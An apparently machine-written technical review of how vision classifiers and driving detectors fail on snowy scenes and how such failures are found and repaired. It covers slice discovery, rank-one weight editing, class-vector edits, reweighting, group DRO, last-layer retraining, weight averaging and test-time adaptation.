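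Their test on 311 vehicles at other sites is a better indication of how the classifier performs in unfamiliar surroundings. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 89%. The F1 score for minivans fell to 0.72, mostly because the classifier gave no answer for a quarter of them, compared with 2.4% in Ann Arbor. There were again too few large vans (9) and commercial trucks (10) to judge performance on them.

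### Whether people draw the right conclusions

The strongest criticism of automatic slice discovery is that a convincing slice can lead a developer to a false conclusion. Johnson and colleagues showed 60 slices to 15 computer science students, who each wrote 12 descriptions of where an object detection model failed. The slices came from Domino, from a similar tool called PlaneSpot or from a random selection of errors. The researchers found enough new images to match 136 of the 180 descriptions and measured the model's accuracy on them.

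By the 20-point criterion, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, against 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two tools.

Slices that looked more coherent were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a slice fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two tools. For example, suppose a test set contains 200 buses in snow and the detector misses 20 of them. A clustering tool groups those 20 together, and the developer concludes that the detector can't see buses in snow. Every picture in the slice supports that conclusion, yet the detector finds 90% of such buses, perhaps as many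 as in clear weather.

A search for snow in VISLIX has the same weakness. One of the six driver-assistance experts who tried the tool typed "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted a slider until it returned eight missed cars and five false alarms. The tool reported a recall of 27%, which works out to 3 of 11 cars found, compared with 78% for all cars in the test. But the search covers only errors, and the tool then adds only the correct detections close to them, so it may have left out cars in snow that the detector found easily. Even if the 11 cars were a fair sample, the true recall could be from about 6% to 61%.

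Yan and colleagues built VISLIX partly in response to Johnson and colleagues. It lets experts question and correct the slices. The experts liked the tool, and one used it to find a group of errors involving people on or near horses that the clustering had missed. But two found its explanations superficial, and some explanations were wrong. According to one explanation, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but the towels had more likely hidden the dog. Checking each conclusion on new images would provide stronger evidence than the experts' approval.

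Zhang and colleagues go further by reversing the order. In GH-ESD, a language model first proposes possible failures, such as "bicycle at night", based partly on general knowledge and partly on descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores every object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the proposal, whether or not the detector got it right. GH-ESD keeps a proposal only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. This addresses the main criticism because correct detections count too.

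On a benchmark that includes 3,769 KITTI driving images, 102 slices from GH-ESD covered 90% of the failure patterns defined by experts, while 3,666 slices from HiBug2 covered 71%. The benchmark is easier than real life because Zhang and colleagues erased every error that fit none of the experts' patterns. They also acknowledge that statistics may not reveal a failure with too few examples. KITTI contains no snow, so no search of it could find a bus in snow.

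*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends treating a discovered slice as a hypothesis and collecting all the relevant images to test it. For buses in snow, that means gathering the images the model got right as well as those it got wrong, before editing or retraining the model. The number of images limits what the test can show. At a measured accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 25 points with 15 images, the minimum Johnson and colleagues accepted, and 15 points with 40, the most they used. With the 20 or so photographs per class that the MIT researchers found on Flickr, it is about 21 points, which is small enough to confirm a large drop in accuracy but not a moderate one.

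## Can a trained classifier be edited directly to cope with snow?

Suppose a developer has confirmed that a classifier mislabels buses on snowy roads, and that turning the road white in a photo alone causes the mistake. Instead of collecting more snowy photos, the developer can edit chosen weights in the trained network using one or a few altered pictures. For their snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues adapted a method from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which could make an image generator draw trees in place of domes.

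### A layer as a memory

VGG16, the network in the snow test, passes a picture through a stack of layers. For every small area of the picture, a layer takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. Bau and colleagues call the first list a key and the second a value, and treat the layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. If the layer only multiplies by a matrix of weights W, then

v = Wk

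where k is the key and v the value. An area of asphalt has one key, and the layer returns a value that later layers have learned to use as evidence of a road. An area of snow has a different key and gets a different value. The edit changes W so that the snow key returns the road value. Later layers then receive roughly the numbers they would have received for asphalt, and whatever they have learned about vehicles on roads applies again.

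The key and the value come from an exemplar, a pair of images before and after an alteration. Santurkar and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and covered it with a snow texture from Flickr. They ran both versions through the network, taking the keys from the snowy version just before the layer and the values from the original just after it. The calculation doesn't use the label "police van".

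### The rank-one update

Many matrices would return the road value for the snow key, and most of them would also scramble the layer's response to everything else. The method looks for the change that moves the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared movements. The solution has the form

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

with these symbols:

- W holds the old weights and W′ the new ones. Both have m rows and n columns, because the layer turns keys of n numbers into values of m numbers.
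- d is a list of n numbers, the main direction of the snow keys (formally, their top eigenvector).
- C is an n × n matrix, the sum of kkᵀ over the keys k of ordinary images. It records which directions the layer meets often, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ is a list of m numbers that sets how far, and which way, the output moves.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a matrix of the same shape as W.

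"Rank-one" means that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹d)ᵀ. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the edit has only 512 adjustable numbers, the entries of Λ, although W has 262,144 weights. For a purely linear layer, Λ has an exact formula. Real layers also include nonlinear operations, such as setting negative numbers to zero, so Santurkar and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹d fixed and find Λ by gradient descent, in many small steps that bring the layer's output closer to the road value.

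The formula also shows where side effects come from. The edit changes the output for any key k by Λ multiplied by a single number, dᵀC⁻¹k. All outputs therefore move in the same direction or its exact opposite, by an amount that depends on the key.

In a small example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, C is the identity matrix, and the snow key is (1, 0). The first output is evidence for winter sports and the second is evidence for a road. The layer currently returns (2, 0) for snow and (0, 2) for asphalt, so the shift is (−2, 2).

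| Area | Key | Share of the shift | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy road | (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Ski slope | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (2.8, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Ski lift | (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The ski slope receives 0.8 of the shift because its key has a similar direction to the snow key. As an unintended side effect of the edit, the ski slope now provides more evidence for a road than for winter sports.

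C can reduce the problem if ski slopes are common among the ordinary images, because C is then larger in their direction and the update avoids that direction. With C equal to the identity plus four times ssᵀ, where s is the ski-slope key, the ski slope receives only 0.33 of the shift. But the ski lift, which did not move in the first version, now moves by −0.79 of the shift. The method therefore protects common things partly by disturbing rare ones. For the snow test, the researchers computed C from the whole ImageNet test set, in which snow is rare, so C probably did little to protect ski slopes.

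### One police van

Editing the last convolutional layer of VGG16 significantly lowered its error rate on Flickr photographs of vehicles on snow, with a consistent improvement across several classes. The exemplar showed none of those vehicles, and its snow was a texture pasted onto a road. The method's main attraction is that one change to how the network treats snow can improve its recognition of vehicles as different as fire trucks and motor scooters. Santurkar and colleagues published the per-class results as a bar chart without exact numbers, and the estimates are rough because there were so few photographs per class.

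Fine-tuning means briefly continuing ordinary training on new examples. It was tried with the same exemplar in two versions, one adjusting only the edited layer and the other adjusting that layer and every later one. Neither improved accuracy on the snowy vehicles. This is unsurprising, since a network trained on a single snowy picture labelled "police van" can reduce its error by learning that snow means police van.

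A second experiment supports this explanation. A version of CLIP labelled household objects "iPod" when they had a piece of paper with that word stuck on them. An edit that mapped the written word to a blank area corrected all of these errors. Fine-tuning all the later layers also corrected many of them, but the model then tended to associate the word with the object in the example image used for fine-tuning.

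The researchers tested the snow edit for side effects on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or from 227 correct images to 224. The classifier scores only about 74% on ImageNet as a whole, and it probably does better on these images because snow helps it recognise things such as skis. These are the images that this kind of edit puts at risk, and it harmed few of them. The two-number example exaggerates the danger, because a real layer has hundreds of dimensions in which a road and a ski slope can differ, and because the skis are still in the picture.

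Three new errors in 246 images are too few to measure the loss of accuracy precisely, and an overall figure doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one class. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so if all three errors were on images of snowplows, accuracy on that class would have fallen by 6 percentage points.

### Wooden wheels and other invented cases

The Flickr set is so small that Santurkar and colleagues also ran a much larger artificial test, using the repainting program they had built for finding shortcuts. Each case combined a concept with a texture, such as wheels with wood or roads with snow. They left out cases where the concept was the object itself, since repainting the dog in a picture of a poodle may remove what makes it a poodle. They then edited the classifier with a few exemplars from one class and measured

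share of errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

counting only images that the classifier had got right before the repainting. The score is negative if an edit causes more errors than it fixes.

With three exemplars, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, though a reduction of 20 points can still leave most of the errors in place. The benefit extended to textures that the exemplars had not used. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class that supplied the exemplars but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes, and adding exemplars often made fine-tuning worse. These results are stronger evidence than the snow photographs because the same contrast appeared across many concepts, two kinds of network and two large image collections.

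The researchers also found that editing worked better when they matched keys to values over the entire image instead of only the repainted area. They attribute this to the unaltered areas, which constrain the update because it has to keep returning the old values there.

Two details of the set-up make the drawbacks of editing look a little smaller than they are. An edit needs only three exemplars, but the researchers chose the layer and learning rate for each case by checking results on 30% of the repainted images. A developer with only three snowy pictures couldn't do that, but could reuse settings that had worked on artificial cases, as the researchers did for the Flickr test. The researchers also accepted any edit that lowered overall accuracy by no more than 0.25%. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, that allows up to 125 extra errors, about the number of photographs in the entire snow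 test.

### What else the edit disturbs

A car that meets snow on the road will often have a blurred or badly lit view as well. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, tested how edited models cope with such changes. They edited VGG16, a vision transformer and CLIP by several methods and, among other tests, ran edited models on ImageNet pictures with artificial blur, noise and weather. Their main measure was

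accuracy of the edited model on altered images − accuracy of the original model on the same images.

The result was almost always negative. The rank-one method lost less than single-layer fine-tuning at every strength of alteration. Brown and colleagues suggest that an edit with fewer free parameters preserves more of the original model's robustness, though they found exceptions. They also built a simpler edit that only restricts the update to low rank, and concluded that this restriction alone explains part of the rank-one method's success.

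A second measure was the edited model's accuracy on altered versions of the edit's own test images minus its accuracy on the originals. This was also negative, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of editing, because blurring images makes any classifier less accurate and the measure doesn't subtract the accuracy the unedited model would have lost.

On the snow photographs, they looked at models partway between the original and the edited one, with weights

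(1 − α)W + αW′

for values of α from 0 to 1. As α rose, accuracy on snowy vehicles generally rose and accuracy on ImageNet fell. The curve was roughly concave, so a developer who settles for half the gain in snow gives up less than half of the ImageNet accuracy that the full edit would cost. Choosing α well still takes snowy test images, and more of them than the edit itself needs.

A stricter approach is to rule out the side effect entirely. In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) edit medical vision transformers by confining the update to a null space, a set of directions that leave the protected representations unchanged. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee that the edit corrects the target errors without disturbing the model's existing knowledge.

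In the two-number example, the direction (0.6, −0.8) is at right angles to the ski-slope key (0.8, 0.6), so an update along it does not move the ski slope. But when the update is large enough to give the snow key its full shift, it moves the ski lift 1.33 times as far in the opposite direction. With hundreds of dimensions, there are more directions to choose from, but each protected direction reduces the choice. Protection is also guaranteed only for the representations included in the calculation, and a car will meet scenes that nobody recorded.

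### Editing from a mistake and its label

To use the rank-one method, the developer must know that snow is the problem, where it is in the picture, and what the network should treat it as. Yang and colleagues, in their 2024 work on vision transformers, object that this information is often unavailable. Their method instead starts from one misclassified image and its correct label.

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and passes them through a series of blocks. The model the researchers used for most tests has 12 blocks. Each block has an attention part, which exchanges information between patches, and a feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately. Using 100 pictures of volleyballs that the model had mistaken for basketballs, the researchers found that changing the feed-forward parts of blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting related errors and leaving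 other answers unchanged.

They then trained a second network to choose which weights in those blocks to change for a given image. It trained on ordinary photographs with a piece of an unrelated photograph pasted in. The pasted piece shifts the model's prediction, and the second network learned to pick weights that could be adjusted to restore the original prediction. When the model makes a real error, the second network selects the weights and ordinary gradient descent adjusts only those.

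For the test, Yang and colleagues collected 2,354 Flickr photographs that the model misclassified and sorted them into 16 groups by the two classes it confused. A school bus that the model calls a snowplow would belong to the "school bus–snowplow" group. Two more groups held computer-generated images, one of oil paintings and one of objects under stage lights. The researchers edited the model on one image and checked the other images in its group. To check for side effects, they used 2,071 unrelated images on which the model was already nearly undecided. This test is more sensitive than one over all of ImageNet, where most images are too easy for a small edit to change the model's answer.

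Almost every method could correct the single image, but few could also correct its neighbours without disturbing unrelated images. The new method had the best trade-off. Corrections made with ROME, a version of the rank-one update for language models, carried over poorly to other images. That result doesn't contradict the police-van test, because the editor here had only one wrong image and its correct label. It didn't have a matched pair of images of the same road with and without snow, which would also have shown which part of the picture to ignore.

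Two or three images from the same group gave better results than one. Unlike the rank-one edit, this method could help a developer who has found a cluster of mislabelled buses but doesn't know what they have in common.

### Subtracting the snow

Kim and Do returned to the snow photographs in 2025 with an approach based on averages. Near the end of a classifier, each image has become a single list of numbers, its representation. A class vector is the average representation of a class in the trained network minus its average in the network before that training:

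κ(bus) = average after training − average before training.

The method computes one class vector from snowy buses and another from ordinary buses. The snowy vector minus the ordinary one is what snow contributes, and the edit subtracts this difference. In an example with invented numbers, ignoring the part from before training, ordinary buses average (3, 1) and snowy buses average (2, 3), so snow contributes (−1, 2). Subtracting that from a snowy bus at (2.2, 2.8) gives (3.2, 0.8), which is close to the average ordinary bus.

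The subtraction can take place while the classifier runs, for images whose representation is similar enough to the class in question. Alternatively, a short round of training, which took 1.2 seconds, can write it into the weights of the last block. Kim and Do tested both versions on three sizes of CLIP's image encoder. The table shows percentage accuracy on the snowy vehicles, averaged over the seven classes, with the standard deviation across classes after the ±.

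| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.2 ± 24.6 | 53.4 ± 29.9 | 60.2 ± 22.5 |
| Retraining on the same few images | 55.8 ± 48.4 | 55.8 ± 48.5 | 75.3 ± 15.5 |
| DirMatch | 72.0 ± 22.8 | 73.9 ± 23.5 | 74.6 ± 16.4 |
| Class vector, applied while running | 69.7 ± 2.6 | 72.2 ± 3.8 | 71.3 ± 3.2 |
| Class vector, written into weights | 72.7 ± 21.4 | 76.2 ± 21.2 | 78.3 ± 16.9 |

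Editing clearly helps here, with gains of 17 to 23 points for the version written into the weights. A random vector of the same length made accuracy much worse, so the direction of the edit matters. The advantage over DirMatch is much less certain. The researchers list seven classes of 20 images, although the original collection had only nine traffic lights. They used about five images per class for the edit, which leaves about 105 for testing. On ViT-B/32, the difference between 73.9% and 76.2% is therefore only two or three photographs. DirMatch is also their own adaptation of the earlier rank-one update, and it trains the network to move each snowy image towards the representation of its class. They did not run the rank-one update itself, so the table doesn't show how it would compare.

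The averages hide large differences between classes. Since no class can score above 100%, an average of 76.2 with a standard deviation of 21.2 means that at least one class was still at about 60% or lower after the edit. The retraining figures for the two smaller encoders are possible only if nearly every class was close to either 0% or 100%, as could happen if the network assigned most images to a few classes. The small spreads in the fourth row probably measure something other than differences between classes, such as the variation between repeated runs, because with 20 images per class, chance alone would make the seven accuracies differ by about 10 points.

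Retraining caught up with editing once more than about 35% of the data was available, or seven of 20 photographs. In this test, editing therefore reduced the data needed by only a few photographs per class. A company with its own test cars could collect that many in a single snowy day for a common vehicle, though perhaps not for a rare one.

Class vectors also need snowy pictures of each class they are meant to fix, whereas the police van helped classes that nobody had photographed in snow. The table covers only the snowy vehicles, and a network that labeled every picture "school bus" would score 100% on the school buses. In separate tests on removing a class from a classifier, the method mostly left the other classes alone, but Kim and Do report no such check for the snow edit. They warn that the method may not work when the data have a long tail, because it relies on each class forming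 a tidy cluster. Heavy snow is a long-tail condition, so the warning applies to the use they propose.

### Language models as editors

In 2026, researchers began using language models to edit classifiers. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave five language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tools to read and change the weights of image classifiers. For each repair, the editor had eight images with correct labels and 64 whose predictions should stay the same. It could see how the network responded to the images but not the images themselves, and it could not use gradient descent. One task was to correct a classifier's errors on a subgroup of images, sketches. Another was to stop a classifier from mistaking one class for another, as in the bus and snowplow problem.

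The language models mostly produced rank-one updates again, this time in the final layer, where each class has its own row of weights. In the simplest version, the editor finds the eight features that most distinguish the images to be fixed from the others. It raises the weights of those features in the correct class's row and lowers them in the wrong class's row, changing 16 weights in all. In the earlier formula, Λ is zero except for those two classes. An edit that raises "school bus" and lowers "snowplow" would therefore not help classify a fire truck in snow, and it might cause some real snowplows to be classified as school buses.

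Ropinski and Kranz also trained networks to be easier to edit, by rehearsing such edits during training and penalising the side effects. On one task, separating two confused classes, this raised the net score, which weighs success against side effects, from 0.46 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.44 to 0.74 for Opus 5.5. In four of the nine settings, ordinary networks were already easy to edit and the preparation added little. A developer would have to choose this method before training the classifier, so it can't help with one already in use.

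Lost accuracy on other images is a serious obstacle. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* that accuracy after these edits stays three to four points below the unedited network's. In the earlier example of 10,000 test images, a successful repair removed 30 errors in snow, but a loss of three points on the 9,900 clear images would add 297.

Li and colleagues instead used a language model agent to find and undo engineering faults in vision models, such as colour channels in the wrong order. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound ones unchanged. One of the models was a Faster R-CNN detector for everyday photographs, so this experiment is closer to driving perception than the others. On the detector, however, the agent repaired only two kinds of fault, both errors in how the model's outputs were arranged, such as box coordinates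 in the wrong order.

Faults like these have a known correct answer because the model worked before someone damaged it. A classifier trained on hardly any images of buses in snow has no earlier working version to restore. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that editing could remove an obstacle but could not add an ability the model lacked. If the same is true of snow, an edit could keep a white road from outweighing a visible bus in the classifier's decision, but it could not teach a model to recognise a stop sign when only a third of it is visible.

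### From classifier to car

The three studies that edited classifiers for snow all tested them on the same collection of about 130 Flickr photographs. The original researchers picked photographs that clearly showed the vehicle, so the collection tests whether a model recognises a plainly visible vehicle in unfamiliar surroundings. It includes few photographs in which falling snow hides most of the vehicle. Reusing one small collection also makes it easier for a method to succeed by suiting those particular photographs.

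The layer that the rank-one method edits applies the same weights at every location in the image, so the edit affects snow on a roof or in a heap at the kerb as well as snow on the road. That does little harm if the model only labels the image, for example as "fire truck". But a perception model that also marks where the car can drive might start marking a snowbank as road. Developers would have to test every output after an edit, including those unrelated to the original fault.

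Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their edit might be inappropriate if the data include classes that a model cannot recognise without snow. A snowplow has a blade and often warning lights, so a model could in principle identify it on a dry road, but a classifier may have learned to rely on the snow. An edit that removes this cue for buses also removes it for snowplows. A self-driving car could then become better at recognising buses in a snowstorm but worse at recognising the snowplows it meets in the same storm.

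Correctly diagnosing the error matters most. Mapping snow to road helps if the white road causes the error. If the detector misses buses in snow because they are far away, or because the camera's exposure is wrong, the edit won't fix the problem, but it will still change how the model treats every other patch of snow.

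## Does retraining on the rare cases work better?

Retraining needs only correctly labelled examples of the failure, whereas editing depends on a correct diagnosis of its cause. Training changes whichever weights reduce the errors, so a developer with 500 labelled images of buses in snow can use them without knowing whether the white road, the distance or the exposure caused the mistakes. Getting the images is the hard part. In Kim and Do's small test, ordinary retraining caught up with editing at about seven photographs per class, but a driving detector has to find vehicles of every kind at every distance, and its developer may have only a handful of snowy examples of each.

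### Making 20 images count for more

The cheapest approach is to get more out of the snowy images already in the training set. Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model is confidently wrong and near zero when it is confidently right. Reweighting multiplies the loss ℓ on each image by a weight w, so that the total is

total loss = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

and rare images get larger weights than common ones. Oversampling shows the rare images to the model more often, which has much the same effect. Either way, the developer has to know which training images are snowy.

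Suppose a training set has 2,000 images and 20 of them are snowy. If each snowy image gets a weight of 99 and each clear one a weight of 1, the two groups have equal total weight, because 20 × 99 = 1,980. Early in training, if the average loss is 0.1 on clear images and 2 on snowy ones, this weighting raises snow's share of the total loss from 17% to 95%, so the model improves mainly in snow.

But a large network can easily memorise 20 images. Their loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 99 has little effect. The network may still treat a white road as evidence of a snowplow and have learned the 20 images only as exceptions, in which case it will mislabel the next snowy bus.

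*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that importance weights changed a network's behaviour early in training, but the effect faded. After enough training, weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones for most ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, a range that includes 99:1. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading with photographs of cats and dogs. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), making reweighted networks larger raised their error on the worst group, because the larger networks relied on the shortcut and memorised the exceptions.

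A penalty on large weights inside the network makes memorising harder, and it restored some of the effect of reweighting in the 2018 experiments. The developer then has to tune the penalty and the weighting of snowy images together, since the strength of the penalty determines how much the 99-fold weighting matters. Reweighting also magnifies labelling mistakes, because one wrong label on a snowy image counts as much as 99 on clear ones, and snowy images are the hardest to label correctly.

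### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights as training goes on instead of fixing them in advance. Its goal is

min_θ max_g E_(x,y)∼P_g [ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, g for a group such as "bus in snow", and E for the average loss over images x with labels y from that group. In words, it looks for the network whose worst group has the lowest possible loss. During training, the method puts more weight on whichever group is currently doing worst, so it needs a group label for every training image.

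Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO also fails when a network memorises its training images. Such a network has almost no loss in any group, so there is nothing to correct. On the hair-colour portraits, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% both with and without group DRO. It rose to 86.7% when they combined group DRO with a penalty on large weights that was 1,000 times stronger than usual, and to 88.3% when they stopped training early instead. Average accuracy fell by one to three points.

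The penalty is harmful on its own. Adding a strong penalty to standard training cut worst-group accuracy on the bird images from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that can't memorise everything has to get some training images wrong, and under standard training the errors fall on the rare ones because they contribute least to the total loss.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding a margin of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. In the snow example, the margin for the 20 snowy images is about ten times the margin for the 1,980 clear ones. Training therefore keeps reducing the loss on the snowy images after the two groups' losses become equal. This makes sense because a low loss on 20 images is weak evidence that the model will recognise the next snowy one.

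Ice on the lens can make some snow images unreadable, a problem the bird images don't have. The loss on those images stays high whatever the network learns, so Group DRO would keep concentrating on them at the expense of groups it could improve. A developer should remove them from the snow group before training.

### Retraining only the last layer

Most of the network may not need retraining. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on bird images in which the background always matched the bird. On images where the two didn't match, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. This rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer, which combines the evidence for each class, gave the background too much weight.

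Their method discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. For snow, the set would contain as many buses on snowy roads as on dry ones, and likewise for snowplows. Only this small set needs subgroup labels, and the training takes minutes. The images should be new to the network. Reusing training images gave clearly worse results, presumably because the network had already fitted them. The 20 snowy images in the example would therefore be of little use unless the developer had held some back from training.

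Kirichenko and colleagues compared their method with several others on the bird images and the hair-colour portraits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Subgroup labels | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Hair, worst group | Hair, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Just Train Twice | For tuning only | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
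| Equal-sized groups | Every training image | 89.1 | Not given | 85.6 | Not given |
| Group DRO | Every training image | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| New last layer | Small balanced set | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Just Train Twice uses one network to find the difficult images, then trains a second with extra weight on them. The equal-sized method discards images from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. In the snow example, it would discard 1,960 of the 2,000 images. The method still does surprisingly well here, probably because the network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet.

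The repair lowered the average by two to seven points in every case where the table includes one. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the background does help predict the label in images that resemble the training set.

Retraining the last layer, like an edit, can't add an ability the network lacks, because the new layer can use only what the earlier layers pass on. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but left the model susceptible to shortcuts.

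*Change is Hard*, the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images and text. Worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for standard training, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. The gains came mostly from datasets with a shortcut or a rare class. The methods helped little when a condition was rare across all classes, and not at all when it was missing from the training data.

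Snow can cause more than one of these problems. A classifier that mistakes a bus for a snowplow because the road is white has learned a shortcut, which these methods handle well. A detector that has seen too few snowy scenes of any kind has the harder problem. There, balancing the groups while training the earlier layers gained about one point, and rebalancing the last layer gained nothing. The benchmark somewhat understates what these methods can do, because its main comparison withheld the subgroup labels, so the methods could balance only the classes. It is also three years old and tested classifiers, not driving detectors.

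### What more real snow does for a detector

Recent experiments on driving detectors have mostly added new images instead of reweighting old ones. Anand and colleagues found that their lidar detector did far better in real snow when trained on snowy scans than on clear ones. They also trained a version on 2,000 scans of each kind. It scored 32.6 for cars, closing 63% of the gap between the clear-trained and snow-trained versions. It closed about as much of the gap for trucks, and 53% for pedestrians.

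Anand and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the clear scans, which they think dilute what the detector learns about snow. But the mixed version also had only half as many snowy scans, so either difference could explain the gap. A developer would normally add snowy scans without removing clear ones. All the versions were tested only on snow, so the results don't show how much clear-weather accuracy the snow-only version lost.

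Retraining can raise a detector's average score while making it worse at finding people. In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) took detectors trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned them on 1,713 driving images from sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. On ordinary camera images, the mean average precision of YOLOv8, a fast detector common in driving research, rose from 33.5 to 39.6. Its score for buses rose from 27.6 to 45.7, but its score for people fell from 37.1 to 29.5. A second detector, RF-DETR, also became worse at finding people. Only 480 of the 10,424 labelled objects in the training images were people, so fine-tuning rewarded the detectors mainly for finding vehicles.

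Mehra and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each kind of weather. These specialists gave unstable results, and the YOLOv8 versions often did worse than the one trained on all four kinds together. This may be mainly because each specialist had only about a quarter of the images. A company that wanted specialists would also have to decide which one to use in mixed rain and snow.

Labelling is the main cost of adding data, and a larger model can do much of it. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* used SAM3, a large vision model that finds objects from a text description, to label images from a pool of more than 155,000, then trained YOLOv8 on those labels. YOLOv8's average score across 24 combinations of road type and difficult weather or light rose from 34.2 to 50.2, close to SAM3's 56.1.

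Weather accounts for only part of this large gain. The original YOLOv8 was trained on everyday photographs, so retraining also adapted it to the car's cameras and roads, and its biggest improvement came in direct sunlight on residential streets. The training images also came from the same drives as the hand-labelled test images, so the detector would probably gain less on roads outside its training data.

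### Averaging the old weights and the new

A developer can limit regressions by moving only part of the way from the old network to the retrained one. The method in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, called PAINT, fine-tunes a model on the weak task and then blends the old and new weights, much as Brown and colleagues later did with the snow edit:

θ_patched = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_fine-tuned

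Testing several values of α between 0 and 1 gives a curve of accuracy on the new task against accuracy on everything else. Suppose the original model scores 60% in snow and 95% in clear weather, and the fine-tuned model scores 90% and 85%. The curve usually bulges upwards, so the halfway model might score 82% in snow and 93% in clear weather, compared with 75% and 90% if the curve were a straight line.

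The experiments used versions of CLIP and nine tasks on which it did poorly, including traffic signs and house numbers. For the largest version, accuracy rose by 15 to 60 percentage points on these tasks and fell by less than one point on ImageNet. Early stopping and gentler fine-tuning reached the same trade-offs but required a separate training run for each one, whereas averaging needs only one run in total. PAINT doesn't need a subgroup label on each training image, but to choose α the developer needs two test sets, one for the weak task and one for everything else.

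A later repair can also undo an earlier one. A small version of CLIP trained on the nine tasks one after another scored 4.6 points below the unpatched model on a combined measure of old and new tasks, but 11 points above it with averaging after each task. Fine-tuning on all nine tasks at once worked best, so a developer with data on snow, fog and glare should probably use all of it in a single patch. However, none of the nine tasks involved bad weather or a driving detector.

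### Adapting during the drive

Test-time adaptation changes the model while the car is driving, using unlabelled images. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) distinguishes adapting to a single new condition from continual adaptation, in which snow may turn to rain and then to darkness without any signal that the condition has changed.

Without labels, the model needs another measure of how well it is doing. A common choice is entropy, which measures uncertainty. For an output with confidence q it is

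H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

or 0.67 at a confidence of 60% and 0.06 at 99%. After each image or batch of images, a small update lowers the entropy. Many methods adjust only the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range, on the theory that a change of weather mainly shifts that range.

A low-entropy prediction is confident but not necessarily correct. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a bus being a snowplow, the update raises that probability. The next update starts from the altered weights, so small errors can build up over many images, a problem called drift.

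In *CD-Buffer*, Song, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested five adaptation methods on real snow with a detector trained on clear scenes. The detector scored 11.0 without adaptation and between 10.6 and 17.2 with it. The best method helped considerably and the worst did slight harm, but even 17.2 is a poor score. Their own method scored 15.4.

To measure drift, Song and colleagues ran the detectors through ten rounds of simulated fog without resetting the weights. In each round, visibility rose from 50 m to 75 m and then 150 m. The table shows the scores at 150 m.

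| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Buffer TTA | 52.1 | 52.2 | 54.1 | 58.9 |
| Pruning TTA | 60.2 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 57.8 |
| ActMAD | 64.7 | 61.0 | 54.1 | 46.7 |
| WHW | 65.5 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| CD-Buffer | 69.9 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 63.5 |

ActMAD, which updates every weight in the network, started well but was worse than no adaptation by round 10. Buffer TTA adapted the slowest and was the only method still improving at the end.

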